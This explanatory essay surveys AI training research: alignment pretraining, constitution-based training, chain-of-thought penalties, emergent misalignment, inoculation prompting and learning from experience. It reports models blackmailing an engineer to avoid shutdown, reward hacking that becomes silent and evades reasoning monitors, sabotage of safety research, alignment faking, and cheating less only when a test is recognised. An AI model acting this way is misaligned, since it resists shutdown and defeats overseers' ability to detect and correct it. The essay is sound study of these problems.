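Rathi and Radford write that most leading laboratories use some basic filtering for safety. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues noted that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Chen and colleagues don't say whether Anthropic used their filter on any model it released.

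The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a fairly conventional filter. The model's developers removed duplicates, sexual and other unsuitable content, and sensitive personal data. They left filters aimed at individual harms for later, and also trained the model for safety after pretraining.

More detail would help outsiders judge decisions about releasing weights. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly. That justification is weak if anyone with the missing data can restore the ability for $80, and a developer cannot take the weights back once people have copied them.

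## Models trained on stories about well-behaved AI

The text a model reads about AI during training may affect how it behaves. The internet has plenty of science fiction about murderous robots and many research papers on how an AI might deceive its developers. When someone tells a freshly pretrained model that it is an AI assistant, the model predicts what such an assistant would do, and it may draw on those descriptions. Researchers call it self-fulfilling misalignment when a model misbehaves because its training text led it to predict that AIs misbehave.

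In *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner calls the problem "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that many kinds of model misbehaviour closely match what people had earlier described online. This is weak evidence, because the match would also appear if those writers had simply predicted the misbehaviour correctly. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled experiment.

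### Four models that read different things about AI

The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text, including its usual discussion of AI. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove most of that discussion and replaced it with other documents from the collection. The blocklist was deliberately broad and flagged about 9% of the text, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. The other two models learned from ordinary text plus artificial documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total and showed AIs behaving well for one model and badly for the other.

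Other language models wrote these documents. Each describes an AI in a difficult situation, what it chooses and why it rejects the alternative. Some are science fiction or film plots, but others imitate research papers, news articles, lectures or textbook chapters, so "stories" is a loose name.

To test the models, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question offers two actions, and the bad one is tempting because it would help an AI keep its goals, gain power or avoid being shut down. In one question, an AI has to design its successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, even though the AI's own preferences may then disappear, or it can make the successor loyal to the AI's values but seemingly obedient to testers.

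For each of 2,671 questions, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI behaves well and as many in which it behaves badly. They generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook, to check whether the models had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

All four models then went through the same post-training on about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The figures after post-training come from tests with a prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

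| Text about AI | Main questions, before post-training | Held-out questions, before | Main questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad conduct added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good conduct added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

A model that guessed at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time. So would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. The ordinary model's 45% is therefore weak evidence that it preferred either kind of conduct, and the rise to 51% could mean only that the model had become worse at telling the options apart. A model that read bad examples only in the last billion tokens before post-training chose the bad action 74% of the time on the main questions and 68% on the held-out ones,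 which is clearer evidence that such examples can create a preference for bad conduct.

Training on stories about well-behaved AI lowered the model's average score on seven capability tests from 49% to 45%. Scores fell by 11 percentage points on two of the tests, one of school science and one of everyday physical reasoning. The researchers trained each kind of model only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

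### Why adding good examples beat removing bad ones

Filtering lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, while adding good examples lowered it to 9%. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered training data contained little about AIs in high-stakes situations, so the model had few examples to draw on when a question described one. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the bad action and then rejects it, showing both why the action is tempting and why the AI should resist. Developers filter out virology to keep a model ignorant of it, but a model trained without examples of a kind of dilemma won't necessarily choose well in it.

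The comparison favours the added documents, because the researchers generated them from the test questions, while the filter removed anything that mentioned AI. The held-out result of 6% rules out simple memorising of answers, but the held-out questions have the same author and format as the others and cover similar subjects.

Documents less like the test helped much less than dense descriptions of AIs in dilemmas. In one trial, the researchers rewrote classic fiction, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, to include a kind AI companion. In another, they trained the model on about 29,000 stories about a virtuous character and then told it that it was that character. Tice and colleagues think these documents may have helped less because most of the words in fiction describe plot and scenery, or because a small model cannot apply a lesson from a gentle story to a high-stakes decision.

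Filtering out text about AI added little to the effect of training on good examples. A model trained with both methods chose badly 4% of the time before post-training and 7% after it, compared with 9% at both points for good examples alone. A developer could skip the filter and avoid losing a lot of harmless text, since the filter removes everything about AI.

### Why bad examples led to a better model

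After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour made bad choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on a lot of such text gives a model a clearer representation of bad behaviour, which makes the behaviour easier for post-training to suppress. Earlier work on toxic text found something similar.

If that were the whole explanation, it shouldn't matter when the model read the documents, but it mattered a great deal:

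| When the model read the documents | Good conduct, before post-training | Good conduct, after | Bad conduct, before | Bad conduct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9% | 9% | 51% | 21% |
| Only in the last tenth | 6% | 14% | 67% | 42% |
| Only in the last billion tokens | 1% | 9% | 74% | 43% |

Models trained on documents about bad conduct only late in training ended up worse than the ordinary model. They were also trained on about a tenth as many of these documents as the model that got them throughout, so either the timing or the amount could explain the difference. The model trained on bad examples throughout began to make better choices early in the last tenth of its training, while it was still getting those examples, and the researchers have no explanation for this. Because each kind of model was trained only once, it would be unwise to train a model on bad examples in the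 hope of improving it.

Stories about well-behaved AI worked nearly as well when added late in training as when included throughout. A developer can therefore train a finished base model on another half a billion tokens without repeating the expensive part of pretraining.

### Post-training may matter more

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* (2025) had questioned the idea before this experiment. It argues that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining text does. Claude, for example, was trained on text about the Terminator and still behaves mostly like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be. The group also discusses an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents about Claude cheating on its tasks made it cheat more, but every kind of post-training that addressed the model's behaviour then sharply reduced the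 cheating. Tice and colleagues later used the group's *AI 2027*, a scenario about dangerous AI, as a source for their questions.

The results of Tice and colleagues partly support the critics. Post-training reversed the ranking of the ordinary model and the model that had read bad examples throughout. But it did not remove the advantage of good examples, which remained effective when the researchers trained the models further on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. The post-training was also light by current standards. It included no reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, which AI Futures Project expects to matter more and more.

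A model can also score low without training on any special documents. OLMo-2 7B, an open model of similar size, chose badly only 8% of the time with the same prompt. Tice and colleagues' post-training mainly targeted toxic or dangerous user requests rather than deception or power-seeking by AIs, so the ordinary model's 34% may be a weak baseline.

AI Futures Project also argued that if stories about badly behaved AI could make a model behave badly, stories about well-behaved AI could make it behave well, which would give developers a cheap new tool. Tice and colleagues found better evidence for this effect of good stories than for the rest of the hypothesis.

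### Does a two-choice answer predict what an agent does?

In a two-choice question, the model is shown a good action and a bad one and only has to pick between them. An agent on a long task has to notice for itself that a decision raises an ethical problem, often while it is trying to finish something else. It may also face many such decisions. If an agent chose badly 9% of the time, independently each time, the chance of at least one bad choice in 20 would be $1 - 0.91^{20}$, or about 85%. Real choices are not independent, but the example shows how a low rate of bad choices on single questions can still mean a high chance of at least one during a long task.

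The questions do measure something, because all the models gave many more bad answers after Tice and colleagues trained them further on harmful advice, including the model trained on good examples. Such training is known to make models behave badly in other areas too. But the answers depend heavily on the role the model is playing. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose the bad action less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A good score therefore shows that a model can identify which answer suits a good assistant and gives it when asked, but not whether it will act like one over several hours of work.

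OpenAI tested this directly in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents showing good conduct and another on 230,000 showing bad conduct, and left the third unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, without any safety training.

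On the two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though their scores were closer together than those of Tice and colleagues' models. In most of the conversation-based tests, good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. The three copies' average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly. Some of these tests set programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, so any model that passed had cheated. The copy trained on good documents did best at not colluding with other agents or falsifying logs, but worst in a test that involved checking a long document.

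This is the best evidence so far that a model can give better answers to such questions without behaving better as an agent. It is not decisive, because 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and the copies had none of the safety training that might have built on the documents' effects. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both kinds of document simply made good and bad conduct more salient, which would help the model learn good conduct later. That would also fit the surprising improvement in the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining.

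Rewarding good conduct directly seems to carry over better, at least in OpenAI's experiments. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for good conduct in realistic scenarios and reported improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training did not cover.

### Training on a description of the character

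Anthropic had better results with documents about its own model. It published Claude's constitution on 21 January 2026, in which Askell and Carlsmith admit that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company uses the constitution.

The researchers started from a failure in test scenarios, where Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of Anthropic's safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools such as email. The researchers think the model treated the unfamiliar scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. In support of this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI had a name other than Claude.

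Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents that discuss the constitution, together with stories about AIs that follow it. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and the narration explained how the character thought and why it acted that way. The stories were not about blackmail, but training on the full set of documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

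These scenarios involve an agent that reads and sends emails, so the improvement went beyond multiple-choice answers. It is unclear why the documents worked here and not at OpenAI. Anthropic's documents included many about Claude and gave reasons for its conduct, while OpenAI's described AIs in general, using scenarios written for someone else's test. Anthropic's success with fiction also contrasts with Tice and colleagues' poor results. Geodesic Research, which ran their experiment, says that Anthropic has not published enough detail for others to repeat its work.

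Anthropic's other experiments show the risk of training a model on scenarios too similar to the test. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios like those in the tests, in which the assistant always behaved well. Bad conduct in three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the assistant's answers also explained the ethical reasons for its choices, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens of such examples. Just 3 million tokens of quite different examples, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, worked equally well.

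The model trained on advice also did better in a wider assessment of its conduct. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training included scenarios like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in less familiar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The 9% that Tice and colleagues measured may not hold in less familiar situations either, since they wrote their documents to match their questions.

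### Reciting a trait and having it

A model may also learn to describe a character without taking it on. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on invented blog posts, emails and papers in which Gemini shows good traits. Early versions could list the traits but did not reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks of work, the documents improved Gemini's behavior in most of the team's tests, including long conversations in which another model tried to make it break its principles. Training on example conversations improved its behavior in every test.

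Small regularities in the examples also had large effects. To teach the model when to take the initiative, the team included conversations in which it asked the user to clarify a vague request. Each conversation was sensible by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because the examples also fitted the simpler rule "always ask".

A model's professed belief may also fail to affect what it learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents in which cheating on a test is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix flaws. The model then expressed this view, even when challenged in a debate. When they next trained it on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, learning to cheat made it behave worse elsewhere, more so than a model that had never read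 the documents. This should not have happened if the model had absorbed the idea that such cheating was harmless. Giving a model the same message in its instructions during the programming tasks did prevent the worse behavior elsewhere.

Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add an association more easily than they can replace one. In another trial, they used documents to link cheating with particular ethical views that the model had not connected with it before, and after learning to cheat, the model expressed those views. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, had some success with an invented word that carried no earlier associations. Their documents taught a 120-billion-parameter model that bad conduct belongs only where that word appears. Later training on risky advice caused less bad conduct elsewhere, but prompts that resembled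 the training ones could still trigger it, and the method was unreliable in a smaller model and a larger one.

A developer who wants to change what a finished model expects of AIs is trying to replace an association, which is harder than forming one. Asking the model about its values is a poor test of whether this has worked, because Jose and Stastny's model gave the intended answers before its behavior got worse.

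## Rewards and penalties with unintended effects

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not developers intended it. A coding model that earns a point when its program passes some tests can write a good program, or it can find a way to pass the tests without one. Scoring well on a reward without doing what the developers meant it to measure is called reward hacking. Penalties for reward hacking can make it harder to detect, and in some experiments a model that learned to reward hack went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

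### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they answer a hard question. Developers read this reasoning, or have another model read it, because it often shows that a model is about to take a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. Google does not normally penalise this reasoning, and gave the accident as an example of why.

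Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives measurements from a small run that Google did not use for any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

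Suppose the run began with 100 hacks, 11 of them silent, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. The run would then have ended with 126 hacks, about 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have quadrupled, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the hacking words would have thought the penalty was working well. The estimate is rough because the 26% refers to features of solutions rather than confirmed hacks.

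In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, the frequency of the hacking words stayed about the same throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop, though the two runs may differ in other ways.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A coding task gives 1 point for passing the tests. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time and a shortcut always passes. The developer wants to subtract 0.8 points for shortcuts, but the grader notices them only when the reasoning mentions them. The table shows the average reward for each kind of attempt:

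| What the model does | No penalty | Penalty for every shortcut | Penalty only for shortcuts it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries honestly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The developer intended the middle column, where honest work earns the most, but got the last one, where silent shortcuts do.

Suppose the model starts with 50% honest attempts, 44% shortcuts that it mentions and 6% silent ones. The average reward in the last column is then about 0.35. Training compares each attempt's reward with this average. Honest attempts are slightly above it (+0.05), mentioned shortcuts are below it (−0.15) and silent ones are far above it (+0.65). At first, honest work and silent shortcuts both become more common, and the penalty appears to help. But silent shortcuts grow faster. Once they make up 20%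 of attempts, with the rest split evenly between honest attempts and mentioned shortcuts, the average is 0.44. Honest attempts earn only 0.40, so training now discourages them too.

This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. Some of its attempts happen to leave out the mention, and those attempts score higher.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported the same effect in March 2025. As Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, they found that reading a model's reasoning detects reward hacking far more accurately than looking only at its actions. When they applied strong training pressure to the reasoning, the models kept hacking but learned to leave their intent out of it. The reasoning is useful as evidence partly because training doesn't reward the model for making it look good.

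### Smaller accidents and a different penalty

OpenAI and Anthropic have made similar mistakes with models they released. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the models that graded some of OpenAI's training could see the reasoning of the models they were grading. At Anthropic, the same thing happened in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

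OpenAI found its error with a new system that scans for such problems, then checked whether the error had done any damage. Access to the reasoning had made no measurable difference to the grades, and a score for how well the reasoning reveals misbehaviour had stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, mostly agrees with OpenAI that the training probably did little harm, but describes a case that these checks would miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the reasoning mentioned a worrying goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked down only those attempts, the penalty would affect 15 attempts in a million (Redwood's own figure is ten times too high). That is too few to show up in either check, but training at a leading company involves so many attempts that it might still teach a model never to mention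 such goals. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

A model's reasoning may become uninformative even if graders never see it. Redwood points out that rewards for final answers can change the reasoning, and that a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning if its developer trains it on an older model's output.

At the British government's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a similar effect from a penalty that has nothing to do with shortcuts. Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point, so that training maximises

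$$r - \beta\, D$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $D$ measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from their starting values, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. Models trained with $\beta = 0.02$ still learned to hack, but their reasoning more often described an honest solution that they did not use, while models trained with $\beta = 0$ discussed the hack more openly.

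This would make sense if the starting model would have written honest-looking reasoning anyway. Keeping that reasoning would then incur no penalty, while the reward for the hack would outweigh the penalty for changing the final answer. The researchers compared only a few runs and do not claim to have established the cause.

### From insecure code to unrelated misconduct

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. The models learned to write such code, but they also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming. Some said humans should be enslaved. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general.

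*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. The effect therefore depended on what the examples implied about the assistant that wrote them, as well as on the flaws in the code.

The examples fit at least two lessons, "write flawed code" and "be an assistant that harms its users". The network that predicted orbits had learned a narrower rule than its designers wanted, but these models learned a broader one, which is also a form of transfer, though an unwelcome one.

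Harmless training examples can also cause misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model then gave some misaligned answers to other questions, which did not happen after training on popular tastes. The size of the effect varies a lot between models. When Golechha and colleagues repeated the insecure-code experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters, the model's average rate of misconduct rose by only about 4 percentage points.

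Training on minor cheating can also lead to serious cheating. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on low-harm hacks raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would do serious harm. The tasks all had a similar structure, so this generalisation is narrower than the one from code to enslaving humans. GPT-4.1 generalised this way more than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, which suggests that scaling can make the problem worse.

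### When reward hacking spreads

Betley's models imitated examples that researchers had chosen. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the same thing could happen when a model discovers which bad behaviour is rewarded. They told a model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either in its prompt or through artificial documents. One way was to end the program before any test could run. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

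The reward depended only on the coding tasks, but once the models had learned to hack the reward, they also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims. Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, varied safety training, and a method called inoculation prompting.

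Experiments on open models in 2026 have had mixed results:

| Study | Models | Reward hacking | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Close to 100% of attempts by the end | Clear increase |
| Golechha and colleagues | Four models, 7 to 120 billion parameters | Common in most runs | Large in some tests, small in others |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Reliable, and partly carried over to new tasks | Almost none |

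Jose and Stastny used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so a model could pass only by cheating. Misconduct rose only in runs where the models learned to hack the tests.

In one test, which Golechha and colleagues also used, the model acts as an assistant at a trading firm. It learns that the board will expand the AI's role if the firm catches one more human manager breaking the rules, and it can invent a violation. In their main experiments, one model framed the manager in 65% of trials after learning about hacks from documents and then being rewarded for using them. Yet it gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of questions like Betley's, a difference that a single average would hide.

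Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied tasks, which required many different tricks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before it hacked, but both it and Kimi scored about zero on Anthropic's tests for wider misconduct, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them on bad examples, as Betley had.

Yudelson and Ivanov think their models learned a set of tricks rather than a disposition to cheat. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried one trick and gave up, even when another would have worked. The researchers also gave them no documents about reward hacking beforehand. Such documents might lead a model to treat hacking as a trait of a bad character, so that learning to hack would also teach it the character's other traits. That is plausible, given how strongly text about AI affected the models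 trained on stories about AI conduct. But the researchers accept that their training may have been too weak. Reward hacking can clearly spread, but nobody can yet predict when.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in its training prompts to produce the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. This seems perverse, since developers normally tell a model to behave well.

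Tan and colleagues demonstrated a harmless unintended effect of training. They trained GPT-4.1 on correct answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then used Spanish and capitals for other questions too. When they added the line "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the trained model answered in English once the line was removed, though often still in capitals.

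They suggest that this works because the line makes the Spanish less surprising. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, training adjusts that token's score in proportion to $1 - p$. Suppose the model gives the first Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the line and 0.9 with it. Then $1 - p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.1, and the adjustment shrinks to about a tenth. Nothing in the prompt predicts the capitals, so the model still has to learn them.

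The same reasoning applies to emergent misalignment. When training prompts said "You are a malicious, evil assistant", three datasets that normally cause broad misalignment, including the insecure code, caused almost none. The prompt already accounts for the bad code, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves as an ordinary assistant. This would also explain why training on insecure code written for educational purposes did not cause broad misalignment. The inoculated models still wrote insecure code, however, because the prompt described malice rather than security flaws.

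Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, used the method to reduce the narrow behaviour itself. They trained a small model only on programs that cheated by storing the expected answer to one visible test. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model later wrote more correct programs and cheated less than one trained without the request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training. It could presumably still learn from the examples how to follow instructions and write valid code.

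Inoculation has also worked in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own attempts. Jose and Stastny trained a model with the line "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". It hacked, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to hack. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters hacked nearly every time with a hint about passing the test, and almost never once the researchers removed the hint.

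The method is unreliable, though. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit in a 7-billion-parameter model, and on two tests, models trained with inoculation lines misbehaved the most. The method's effect can also depend heavily on wording. In an experiment on flattery, Wichers and colleagues used a line that told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct. When they replaced "behave" with "respond", the line became much less effective.

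A line usually works better if it strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that many lines fail to do this, perhaps because the model refuses harmful requests. The method could therefore be hardest to use on models that already behave well. A developer also has to know what the unwanted behaviour is to ask for it. The behaviour may also return, since Tan and colleagues found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in an inoculated model.

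### Careless rewards and unexamined ones

These results give critics of shaping a good argument that developers who cannot predict its effects might do better to intervene less. After Google's penalty, the model hacked at least as much as before, but its reasoning contained less evidence of it. Betley's comparisons and the inoculation experiments show that a small change in context can alter what a model learns from the same examples.

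But intervening less would not fix the original problem. The hacking came from the reward for passing tests, which developers need even if they care only about capability. In the invented table, every shortcut still earns 1 point without the penalty, while an honest attempt earns 0.4. Rewards for capability can also teach a model to think about how its work is graded. OpenAI published an example from a late stage of such training in which a model told not to write code considered whether anyone would know if it did, then decided to obey.

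Developers should examine the rewards they already use before adding penalties, because those rewards shape conduct whether or not anyone intends it. The most direct remedy is to repair the task, since training does not reinforce a shortcut that earns no reward. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes in their programming tasks, training on the repaired tasks did not increase misconduct. Large training runs contain too many tasks for developers to find every loophole, so inoculation may help with those they miss.

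Recent models show that reward hacking can become much rarer. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan published tests covering 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The scores don't show which training methods caused the differences.

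Low cheating rates in tests may also overstate the improvement. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a different set of tests, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. On one task where Fable 5.2 often cheated, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative because they come from a few days' work, and the large drop comes from a single task. But they fit the other experiments. Training that rewards a model for not cheating in tests can teach it not to cheat, or only not to cheat when it recognises a test.

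## The proposal to let AI learn from its own experience

The models in the reward-hacking experiments had all learned from human writing before they received any reward. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that relying on human data now holds AI back, and that future agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at Go, and Richard Sutton wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. Some critics accept the forecast but find it alarming, because such an agent's aims would come from its reward, and nobody knows how to write a reward that reliably produces good aims.

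### Learning from streams of experience

A chatbot typically answers a question and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. Silver and Sutton want agents that live in one long stream of actions and observations, as animals do. Their example is a health assistant that follows a user's sleep, activity and diet for months. It could recommend a gym or a podcast, check how the user's heart rate changes, and adjust its advice. It would also build a world model to predict such effects, so it could compare plans before trying them.

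The rewards would change too. Today a human expert often judges an answer before anyone has acted on it. Silver and Sutton think this caps the agent's performance, since it can't discover a strategy that the expert doesn't appreciate. They prefer grounded rewards, which come from the consequences of an action, such as exam results, the strength of a new material or a user's report that a cake tasted good.

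They support this with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and an agent that only imitates people can't do that.

The AI proofs of 2026 support half of this proposal. Claude went beyond its training text, but only after learning from a great deal of human mathematics. Silver and Sutton's example, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more. Both cases favour adding experience to human data, but neither shows that an agent could do without the human data.

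### The precedent of AlphaZero

The best evidence for leaving human data out comes from board games. AlphaGo began by studying human games, whereas its successor AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its network looks at a position and gives a probability $p(a)$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search program uses both to look ahead, and arrives at better move probabilities $\pi(a)$. AlphaZero plays against itself with these, and training then reduces

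$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a)$$

where $z$ is the actual result. (A small extra term keeps the weights from growing too large.) The first part makes the estimates more accurate, and the second makes the network prefer the moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network better moves to learn from.

Huang and Lin, who are investors in Silver's company, credit the removal of human games with a rise in Go rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000 in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. On this scale, also used in chess, a player 1,300 points behind would expect to win about one game in 1,800. The comparison overstates the benefit of removing human games, because the later program, AlphaGo Zero, also had a better network design. DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero contains a fairer comparison, between two versions with much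 the same design. The one that started from human games had a rating of 4,858, and the one without them had 5,185. At that gap, the version without human games would win about 87% of games, a clear but much smaller advantage.

Games also make learning from experience unusually easy. The rules define exactly what each move does and who has won, and a computer can play very fast. AlphaZero practised chess on about 44 million games, which would have taken 5,000 years at an hour each. Silver and Sutton accept that agents of this kind never moved from simulations with exact rewards to open-ended problems with vague ones. They think this move is now possible because agents can use computers as people do, and because reinforcement learning has started to work on open-ended reasoning.

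### What Silver and Sutton are building

Silver left Google DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, Europe's largest first investment round, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. The British government also invested. In June the company chose Google to supply its computing, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, described it as having "grand ambitions and no product". By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that mastered the video game StarCraft II. Its announcements have been about funding, staff and computing, so the method can't be judged yet.

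The plan is stricter than the 2025 paper, in which Silver and Sutton wrote that agents would learn "predominantly" from experience. Huang and Lin describe a system that uses no pretraining or imitation and is meant to rediscover even language for itself, in a world built to teach it.

Sutton has taken a different route. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left game developer John Carmack's company in July to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and his cofounder argue that the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations. If they are right, Silver's agent will learn a good deal about its purpose-built world and less about ours. Continual learning faces the obstacle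 of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones, though Sutton considers this entirely curable.

### Turing's child machine had a teacher

The idea of a machine that starts with little knowledge and learns the rest is as old as the field. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared a child's brain to a notebook with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets.

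Turing thought rewards and punishments could be only part of his machine's education. If a teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment conveys at most one yes-or-no answer. If a poem has 250 words, each from a vocabulary of about 1,000, a pupil needs about ten such answers to identify each word. Learning the whole poem would take some 2,500 answers, though a teacher could just read it aloud. Turing joked that a child who learned a poem this way, with a blow for every "no", would end up very sore. He therefore also wanted the teacher to be able to give the machine orders in a language.

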